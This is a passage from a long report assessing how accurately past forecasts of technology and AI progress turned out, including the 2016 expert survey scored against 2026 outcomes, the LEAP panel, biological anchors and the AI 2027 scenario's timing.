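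Regulation slows medicine down, but it can't be the whole explanation. Darwin's main example is a treatment his team announced in 1999, which combined drugs with mild cooling to revive dogs after 16 minutes without a heartbeat. NXY-059, a chemical relative of one of those drugs, protected the brains of laboratory animals. Regulators allowed a trial in more than 3,000 stroke patients, and in 2006 its sponsors announced that the drug had not helped them. A drug developer may spend ten years on trials before learning that a treatment works only in animals, while a chip designer can often find out within months whether a new circuit works.

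Medical forecasters have done better when they had a trend to extend. In a 1987 survey, 227 scientists predicted that doctors would cure 67% of cancers in the 21st century, up from 54% at the time. By 2010, 66% of patients were surviving at least five years, according to *How Did Experts Do in Predicting What Medicine Would Look Like* (2010). Survival figures can rise because doctors find cancers earlier, so the match doesn't prove that the scientists foresaw better treatments. Heart specialists in the same survey were badly wrong to expect that bypass surgery would become largely unnecessary.

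Kott and Perconti describe another test, in which researchers checked 18 forecasts about mental health care 30 years after they were made and found 13 correct. Half of the 18 predicted that something would not happen. Guessing would get nine right on average, and 13 or more only about 5% of the time. Some of the apparent difference between medicine and computing may therefore come from what people choose to forecast. Darwin and Harris mostly predicted new treatments, whereas many computing forecasts required only that existing machines become cheaper.

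### How often trends break

A formula that extends a trend will fail if the trend suddenly breaks. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group concerned with the future of AI, looks at how often this has happened. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. If it is now 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

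AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had at least one of more than 100 years. Some of the records were so patchy or irregular that an apparent jump might mean little. In 12 trends (32%), at least one jump of more than 100 years was clearly outside the earlier pattern. Ten events caused these clear jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the atomic bomb and the discovery of a new superconductor in 1987.

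The 32% probably overstates how often trends break. The researchers started from around ninety suggested technologies that might have jumped, so they were less likely to examine smooth trends (AI Impacts, 2019). But they may have missed some jumps, because they followed some trends for only a short time. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies, using a looser standard.

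The yearly rate of jumps is more useful for a ten-year forecast. On average, each of the 38 trends made a clear jump of more than 100 years' progress about once every 1,000 years. At that rate, someone who follows 100 trends for ten years should expect to see about one such jump. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, so the current rate may be higher, although older records are less complete.

Forecasters could have predicted some of the jumps with better methods. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft became faster gradually after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Forecasters could have expected this jump in the speed of ocean crossings if they had tracked the speed and range of aircraft as well as ships. They could not have predicted the atomic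 bomb this way in 1935, because physicists had not yet discovered fission.

Sudden jumps are also a poor guide to fundamental advances. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to around 400 years of progress at the previous rate. But it was a very large version of a known technology, and it lost money for years. Penicillin did not cause even a ten-year jump in the decline of US syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had an effective, though unpleasant, treatment. The neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 did not cause a ten-year jump in accuracy either, although only two years of earlier contest results were available for comparison. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend correctly without foreseeing the advance that keeps it going.

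A trend can also continue at a new rate. Grace counted sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that space launch costs have followed Wright's law closely, but that since about 2010 they have fallen faster with each doubling of the total payload sent into orbit. A forecaster in 2005 would have extended the slower trend.

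### Incentives, optimism and vague questions

Experts may know more than they are willing to say in public. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though this has happened with solar power. Fear of ridicule could explain why experts were too cautious about energy costs, but the formulas' forecasts were too cautious as well, so it can't explain the error the two had in common.

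Optimism about one's own field pushes forecasts the other way. It could account for the UK survey's hopeful dates and the low forecasts of nuclear costs. Darwin thought his worst predictions were probably those about protecting the brain after the heart stops, which was his own speciality and the subject on which he had tried hardest to be realistic. But specialists in wind power expected too little progress. If organisers made every expert's forecast less optimistic by the same amount, some forecasts would improve and others would get worse.

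Vague questions make forecasts harder to score, but they can't explain the errors in energy forecasts, because the price of a watt of solar capacity is a precise quantity.

Without probabilities, readers may not know how confident a forecaster is. Darwin later said that even while writing the 1988 forecast, he doubted that much of it would happen within 20 years, but felt he had to come up with something. If he had given each prediction a probability, readers would have known about his doubts.

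### What better methods can remove

Precise questions and stated probabilities remove much of the confusion about whether a forecast came true. Asking experts about what they know best can also help. In 2024 Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much customisation they needed, and used the answers to estimate how quickly costs would fall. The resulting cost ranges overlapped by 83–100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Three technologies are too few to show that the method is reliable, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones. Still, the method could be useful for technologies with no cost record.

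Where a long record exists, simple trend extrapolation is hard to beat. Even the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was no more accurate than assuming that current trends would continue.

Farmer and Lafond's formula also shows that a longer record reduces forecast error only up to a point. For a ten-year forecast, *h* + *h*²/*m* is 30 with five yearly changes, 13 with 33 and 10 with an unlimited number. If shocks are as large as those for solar panels, going from five yearly changes to 33 reduces the typical error from a factor of 2.3 to 1.7, but no record can reduce it below 1.6. With 33 yearly changes, about three-quarters of the expected squared error comes from future shocks. Farmer and Lafond expect that data on production, research spending and patents could improve the forecasts, perhaps by giving early signs of some of those shocks.

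All these improvements require something to measure or at least describe. In 2005 a forecaster could have extrapolated the cost of editing genes with zinc-finger nucleases to 2015, and even allowed for a sudden fall, but there were no data yet on CRISPR editing.

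## How have AI forecasts made about ten years ago turned out?

In 2016, AI researchers were roughly right about how many tasks on a list machines would master by 2026, but much less accurate about which ones. They overestimated progress in robots that handle objects and greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. Neither they nor an expert committee that reported the same year foresaw that one kind of program would account for most of the progress.

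### Lighthill and the early forecasts

AI's founders were optimistic. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

In 1972 the UK's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, whether AI deserved more money. After two months' work, he approved of research on practical automation and on computer models of the brain in the *Lighthill Report* (1973). He was scathing about attempts to link the two by building general-purpose robots and problem solvers. He thought these programs failed because the number of possibilities they had to consider exploded as they were given more knowledge. He expected practical automation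 and brain modelling to advance separately over the next 25 years, while general-purpose work lost prestige and then funding.

Lighthill rightly doubted the respected scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Computer scientists as a group were more cautious. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 of them, in which roughly similar numbers thought AI would match people in 20 years, in 50 years, or later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that these answers were not especially optimistic. The 20-year date, 1992, was clearly too early, and the 50-year date, 2022, was the year ChatGPT appeared.

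In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Martin Lam (1990), a former civil servant, concluded that Lighthill's report had probably got more right than wrong. Lighthill had called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and said the money spent on recognising ordinary speech was wasted. In 1990 machines still could not read most handwriting, and no company was selling a system that transcribed continuous speech. But Lighthill had been too pessimistic about machine translation, which the European Commission was already using for official documents. He also hadn't foreseen that engineers would turn neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, into practical tools.

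Lam acknowledged that Lighthill's report might have been partly self-fulfilling. It damaged confidence in British AI research for almost a decade, which may have prevented some of the progress Lighthill doubted.

Lam would have judged Lighthill's forecasts less favourably seven years later, in 1997, when the 25-year period they covered ended. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a US company began selling software for continuous dictation, and the US Postal Service started using machines to read handwritten addresses. Lighthill was still right that no general-purpose system would arrive in the 20th century, but several of the narrower goals he had dismissed were now within reach.

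### What researchers expected in 2016

A much more detailed set of forecasts, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), has now reached its ten-year date. Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Among other things, the survey covered 32 specific tasks, including translation, essay writing, poker and folding laundry.

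Each person saw four tasks chosen at random, so no more than about 44 people judged each one. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year, even if no laboratory had tried.

Grace and colleagues asked some people how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings often produced different forecasts, although they should have produced the same ones. For example, people asked for years gave a 50% chance that AI could write a high-grade history essay within seven years, while those asked for probabilities gave it only a 25% chance within ten.

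Among respondents asked for years, the median gave at least even odds within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language (20 years), writing a bestseller (30), matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates (35), and proving theorems fit for top journals (50). Among those asked for probabilities, the median gave at least even odds for only 16. Adding up the medians gives an expected total of about 13 tasks feasible by 2026 for the group asked for probabilities, and at least 18 for the group asked for years.

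AI Impacts says that asking for probabilities consistently produces later forecasts than asking for dates, but the effect varied between tasks. For fifteen tasks, the median date was exactly ten years away. People who were instead asked for the chance of these tasks being achieved within ten years gave less than 50% for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five and more than 50% for three.

The wording mattered even more for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years, but those asked how likely it was within 40 years said 30%. A separate question about automating every occupation produced a median of 90 years, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Later surveys gave a much earlier date for HLMI.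 The researchers surveyed in 2016 clearly had no settled view of the distant future. Their forecasts for particular tasks are a better test because they can be checked.

### The score after six and a half years

The research organisation Rethink Priorities made an early check of one survey's forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). It used the answers of respondents who had been asked to name years, and looked for public evidence that AI systems had reached each milestone by February 2023. It judged that AI had reached 10 milestones, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers surveyed had expected about 9.

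The Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. It would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task correspondingly sooner. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. The researchers therefore seem to have had some idea of both the overall pace of progress and the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks.

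Rethink Priorities' method probably made the score slightly worse than it should have been, because it rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the survey. For example, the median researcher gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python programs within three years and a 50% chance within ten. AI had met that milestone by the date of the check. A straight line between the two points gives about a 24% chance by that date, but the scoring used 10%.

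The researchers had given eight tasks at least even odds of being achieved by then, and AI had achieved four. The other four were laundry and three kinds of video game: StarCraft 2, Angry Birds, and Atari games learned in 20 minutes. AI had also achieved six of the 24 tasks they had given lower odds, including writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Rethink Priorities concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

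In February 2023, ChatGPT's history essays were not good enough to meet the standard. A teacher gave one 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. The person scoring the forecasts thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following month, probably met the standard.

### The same forecasts at ten years

The table tracks 18 of the 32 tasks to 2026. They include the four that the researchers expected to take longest, the three that need a robot body, and a mix of language, game and music tasks. The verdicts are this report's own, and others could reasonably disagree with several. "Disputed" means that AI has done something close to, but not quite, what the survey described, or that suitable tests are lacking.

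| Task | Even odds by | Chance by 2026 | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 70% | Met | Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 50% | Met | Rethink Priorities judged it met by 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | Met | Language models do this for most widely used languages |
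| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 25% | Met | GPT-4 and later models |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Met | Now routine for language models |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2026 | 30% | Met | A robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human record in 2026 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 5% | Met | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems; the top student got 90 |
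| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players using only video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | Disputed | AlphaStar beat professionals in 2019, but received data directly from the game |
| Handle phone banking as well as staff | 2022 | 40% | Disputed | Banks use voice bots, but an Australian bank reversed 45 related job cuts in 2025 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Disputed | Agent57 beat the human baseline on a standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
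| Read aloud like a voice actor, even to an expert listener | 2026 | 50% | Disputed | Ordinary listeners often can't tell; experts are a harder test |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 27.5% | Disputed | An AI-generated song topped a smaller chart, for country downloads, in 2025 |
| Translate a newly found language from one document | 2036 | 20% | Disputed | Gemini learned to translate Kalamang in 2024, but with the help of a grammar book |
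| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | Disputed | AI has solved famous open problems, but people had posed them |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | 55% | Unmet | Robots have folded clothes, but more slowly |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2025 | 10% | Unmet | The strongest programs trained on millions of games |
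| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 57.5% | Unmet | Robots have copied small structures |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 1% | Unmet | No AI-written book is known to have made the list |

AI has done seven of the 18 tasks and failed at four, and the other seven are disputed, so the number of successes is between 7 and 14. The probabilities in the table add up to 6.7 expected successes, and the forecasts from people who were asked to name a year imply at least 9.3. Both are roughly consistent with that range, so the researchers' sense of the overall pace still looks reasonable.

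Their forecasts for individual tasks look worse. The probabilities in the table get a Brier score of 0.26 if every disputed task counts as a failure and 0.36 if every one counts as a success, both worse than answering 50% throughout. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 0.21 from 2023 because the tasks and the method differ, but the researchers' judgement of which tasks AI would be able to do first no longer looks impressive.

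The Putnam forecast was the biggest clear mistake. The researchers gave a machine a 5% chance of beating the best student's score by 2026 and a 50% chance within 35 years, but one did it after nine. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), AI models now outperform human baselines on competition-level mathematics more generally.

Robots had mixed results. In April 2026 a robot made by the Chinese company Honor steered itself through a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, over six minutes faster than any person has run one. At that average pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, also well under the human record. The researchers had expected laundry to be easier for robots than running, but the same Stanford index finds that robots do well in controlled settings and poorly at household tasks, as Computer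 Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) reports. A runner repeats similar movements on a known course, whereas every crumpled shirt has a different shape.

A task may be feasible even if nobody has publicly demonstrated it. The researchers gave the Angry Birds task a 90% chance of being achieved within six years, but Rethink Priorities found no public success in 2023. A leading laboratory might have succeeded by then if it had seriously tried, but it had little to gain from doing so. The same could be true of learning Go from fewer games. This explanation is much weaker for laundry, since several companies are trying hard to sell household robots.

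### Stanford's picture of 2030

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), published in the same year as the survey, describes how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. A panel of 17 people, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote it for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its forecasts extend another four years, and most of them lack probabilities.

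The panel made its boldest predictions about transport. It wrote that self-driving vehicles would "soon be commonplace" and that city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work. It also expected traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. The panel was right that the technology would work: Waymo has carried paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver since 2020 and has expanded to several other cities. But people still drive nearly all the cars in North America, and traffic jams are still a problem there.

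AI Impacts' survey had a similar result for trucks. Under both wordings of the question, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines could do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply by 2026. The company Aurora began moving freight without a human driver in Texas in 2025, but only on selected routes, which falls short of the whole job.

In education, the panel expected AI tutors to spread if schools could combine them with face-to-face teaching. The Decoder reports that four out of five US students use AI for schoolwork, while only half of middle and high schools have policies on it. The panel foresaw wide use but didn't foresee that most of it would come through general chatbots that students could use on their own.

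The panel was also right that researchers would move from systems that react to set phrases to ones that hold a conversation, and that automatic translation between speakers was close. It anticipated the risks less well. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, which was defensible in 2016, but the 2026 panel says that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

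### The radiologists who kept their jobs

The best-known forecast from 2016 that expected progress too soon came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later shared a Nobel Prize in physics. At a conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

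Hospitals and medical schools ignored Hinton's advice. In 2025 US training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, a record at the time. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016. Following the advice would have worsened a shortage of radiologists.

Hinton's claim about the technology was better than his advice about jobs. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, doctors who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29% more cancers, and their scan-reading workload fell by 44%. However, the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show that AI could replace them. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

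Even a machine that read scans perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes carrying out procedures, discussing cases with other doctors and taking responsibility for the diagnosis. Demand for scans has also kept growing, so radiologists still have enough work even when scans are read faster. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence was more accurate when it predicted that in many fields AI would replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term, and that medical systems would have to work closely with doctors to gain their trust.

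### Did anyone expect general-purpose language models?

Language models account for five of the seven successes in the table: answering factual questions, translating, writing essays, writing Python code and solving problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. These models learn by predicting text, and with further training they can answer questions, write programs and solve problems. The survey listed such tasks separately, and none of its 32 items covered whether one system would do many of them.

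The researchers did appreciate how much AI depended on computing power. The survey asked them to imagine that computing hardware had become only 5 times cheaper over the previous decade, instead of the actual 20 times. Their median answer was that AI would have made 50% less progress, the same as if progress in algorithms had been halved. But they seem not to have expected that much larger models would become so versatile.

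In answer to another question, 74 researchers described what people most misunderstood about AI. Nine said people underestimated how far AI was from handling general, open-ended tasks, and 13 said people underestimated how long human-level AI would take at the current rate of progress. Only two said people overestimated how far away human-level AI was.

Stone's panel said more explicitly, and correctly, that there was no "general purpose" AI in 2016 and that each application took years of specialised research. But it still described AI in 2030 mainly as separate systems for driving, medicine, teaching and policing. It named several things that language models would need, including huge data sets, large-scale computing and neural networks that process language, but did not suggest that together they might produce one system for all these uses.

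The panel also wrote that AI does not deliver a life-changing product "as a bolt from the blue". This was partly right in the case of ChatGPT, because OpenAI had been improving its language models for more than four years before releasing it. But most of the public saw none of those steps, so ChatGPT, which gained about 100 million users in two months, probably seemed sudden to them.

The decisive work was published after 2016. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017, and OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a single large model could do many tasks after seeing just a few examples. The 2016 researchers named many of the right milestones but did not foresee the fundamental advance that led to them.

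Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports the latest AI100 panel's conclusion that few people predicted today's AI "even five years ago", which was after GPT-3's release. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, says that powerful general-purpose tools have gone from speculation to everyday reality since 2021, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel's remark is an impression, not a count of forecasts, but the 2022 tournament supports it, since both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's progress over the next three years.

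The basic idea of a general system was much older. John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, wrote in his reply to Lighthill, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that researchers would keep inventing general schemes for solving any kind of problem, and that one of them would most likely prove adequate eventually. He gave no date, and he wished the inventors would be more guarded about their hopes. The schemes he had in mind needed people to supply the relevant knowledge, whereas language models get most of theirs from text.

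## How have AI forecasts made since 2020 turned out?

Since 2020, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, with the largest errors in mathematics. A small group who expected extremely fast progress were somewhat too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on total output or employment.

These results cover only one to six years, so they only partly test ten-year forecasting. They can show that a long-range forecast has already gone wrong, but not that anyone can forecast accurately ten years ahead.

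### A date that keeps getting closer

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving, according to the researchers' combined answers. The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

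| Survey | Respondents | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Over about eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years. About eight of those years are simply time that passed, so the expected date moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Both dates can't be good estimates. If 2042 is about right, researchers in 2016 expected HLMI 19 years too late.

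Forecasters should revise their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but if they use evidence well, their revisions should sometimes move the date earlier and sometimes later. If they can tell that next year's news will probably move the date earlier, they should move it now. The survey's date has moved earlier every time, whereas the expected date for fusion power has repeatedly moved later. Both patterns suggest that the earlier forecasts were wrong.

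There were only three steps, though, and the first was tiny. To produce a single date, analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both stages require judgement, so a change of two years may mean nothing. The biggest step came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. But AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so part of the change may come from asking different people.

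As in 2016, the forecast date depends heavily on the question asked. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Only 10% of the people invited replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

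In *FAQ*, a guide to the surveys' methods, Grace reports that researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others and were less likely to respond, which would have made the 2023 date too late. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

### Mathematics

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can check those dates directly. But the December 2024 survey also asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000. The median researcher expected this in about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes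 problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Todd notes that formal validation of the solution could take several years.

The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, but if the solution is confirmed, it came in less than two. If the event had been equally likely in every year, a median 29 years away would imply only about a 4% chance of it happening so soon, though one early result doesn't prove the median wrong.

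Other forecasters did little better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and writes about AI, had expected faster progress than most people, but he gave only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. If the problem counts as solved, his Brier score on that question is 0.86.

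Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the result. When Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt now looks right, but one correct forecast doesn't show whether he had better judgement or was just more optimistic than everyone else.

The error was about when a milestone would be reached. The problems were well known, and mathematicians had long agreed on what would count as a solution. Todd says he wrongly expected AI to answer hard questions with known answers well before it had new insights of its own. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems, so Navier–Stokes was not an isolated result.

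### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to ask the same people for forecasts every month, whereas most expert surveys collect answers only once. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. Some questions resolve within months and others in 2030 or 2040, so researchers can check the early answers and track how forecasts on the later ones change.

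The experts disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. Someone who consults a single expert therefore learns much less about expert opinion than the expert's confidence suggests.

The table compares some of the panel's early forecasts with the outcomes. Most of the figures are Todd's. The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the time horizon figures come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

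| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Mostly below 32% for the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
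| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Mostly about 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The coding forecast went wrong fastest. By the end of 2025, the best model had passed the score that the median expert expected five years later. The panel answered the time-horizon question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR, which makes the measurements, published a result for an Anthropic model that was only 24 minutes short of the superforecasters' figure for December.

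Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, and both probably apply to other forecasters. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. When a model is improving steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two each time will soon forecast far too low.

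The trend sped up partly because developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. Smith reports that, in the AI100 panel's view, the main advances of the past five years came from making models and their training data larger, but limits on data and computing have moved the frontier towards reasoning. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend had not allowed for this change in methods.

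Todd concludes that superforecasters were less accurate than AI experts. The same was true of AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament, but the difference may be disappearing. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

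### What the panel's long-range answers mean

One of the panel's best-known results was worded incorrectly. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days and independently develop cures for cancer. A reader pointed out that the panel's members had actually forecast what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to the state of AI at the end of 2030.

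An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" expects the other 77% to choose something else, and may therefore think it almost impossible that AI will do everything in the "rapid" scenario. A scenario can also be the closest of the three to what happens without being accurate, so the 23% can't be scored as the probability of a cure for cancer.

In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. The definition covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. That is easier than HLMI, which must do every task more cheaply than people, yet AI researchers had given HLMI an earlier date, 2042. Different people answered the two questions, and waiting for most of a panel to agree could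 add some years. Even so, the easier milestone was given a date eight years later, so both dates should be treated as rough.

### Biological anchors

The most detailed long-range AI forecast of the period came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", tried to calculate when AI would match human abilities from the growth of computing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on a widely read blog, describes the model, which had five steps:

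1. Start from the largest AI of the day. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ calculations.
2. Estimate how much more computing developers will be able to buy each year, from the growth in what they are willing to spend and the fall in its price.
3. Multiply this by the yearly improvement in algorithms, since a better algorithm gets more from the same number of calculations. The result is called effective compute.
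4. Guess how much effective compute a human-level AI would need. Cotra used a weighted average of five guesses, including some based on the computing capacity of the human brain.
5. Find the year when the available amount reaches the required amount.

The forecast was around 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the forecast to 2043.

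According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra got most of the hard parts right. She expected larger training runs to keep producing better AI, which many people doubted in 2020. She also foresaw the enormous investment in data centres, and came close on both spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and a later estimate put the figure at 200%, a tripling every year.

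The gap grows quickly. Over ten years, an improvement of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by 59,000. Suppose that human-level AI needs ten billion times GPT-3's effective compute, and that the amount of computing grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate in the later estimate. If algorithms improved at Cotra's rate of 30% a year, developers would reach the target after 15 years. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, they would reach it in fewer than ten. The error in the date would be larger if computing grew more slowly, because more of the progress would have to come from algorithms.

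Cotra took her figure mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the winning program of 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 70% a year. She then lowered the rate because she suspected that progress on simple, well-defined tests was unusually fast. Later research suggested that progress on this test was unusually slow. By 2020 matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while methods for the most advanced systems were improving much faster. Lowering the rate made her error larger, though even 70% a year would have been far too low.

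She had also warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any of the model's other three main parts. By the review's own figures, algorithms have since contributed almost as much to the growth in effective compute as the computing itself. The rate of algorithmic improvement had the weakest evidence of any part of the model, yet it is the closest that a model like this can come to forecasting inventions nobody has described.

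The judgment that the model's date was about 20 years too late is provisional, because human-level AI doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's date with current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040 when she revised it in 2022.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, made the opposite mistake. It describes how AI could automate programming and then AI research in 2027, leading within months to systems far beyond human ability. The scenario contains many specific numbers, which its authors were able to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, with a score of 1 meaning exactly as fast as predicted.

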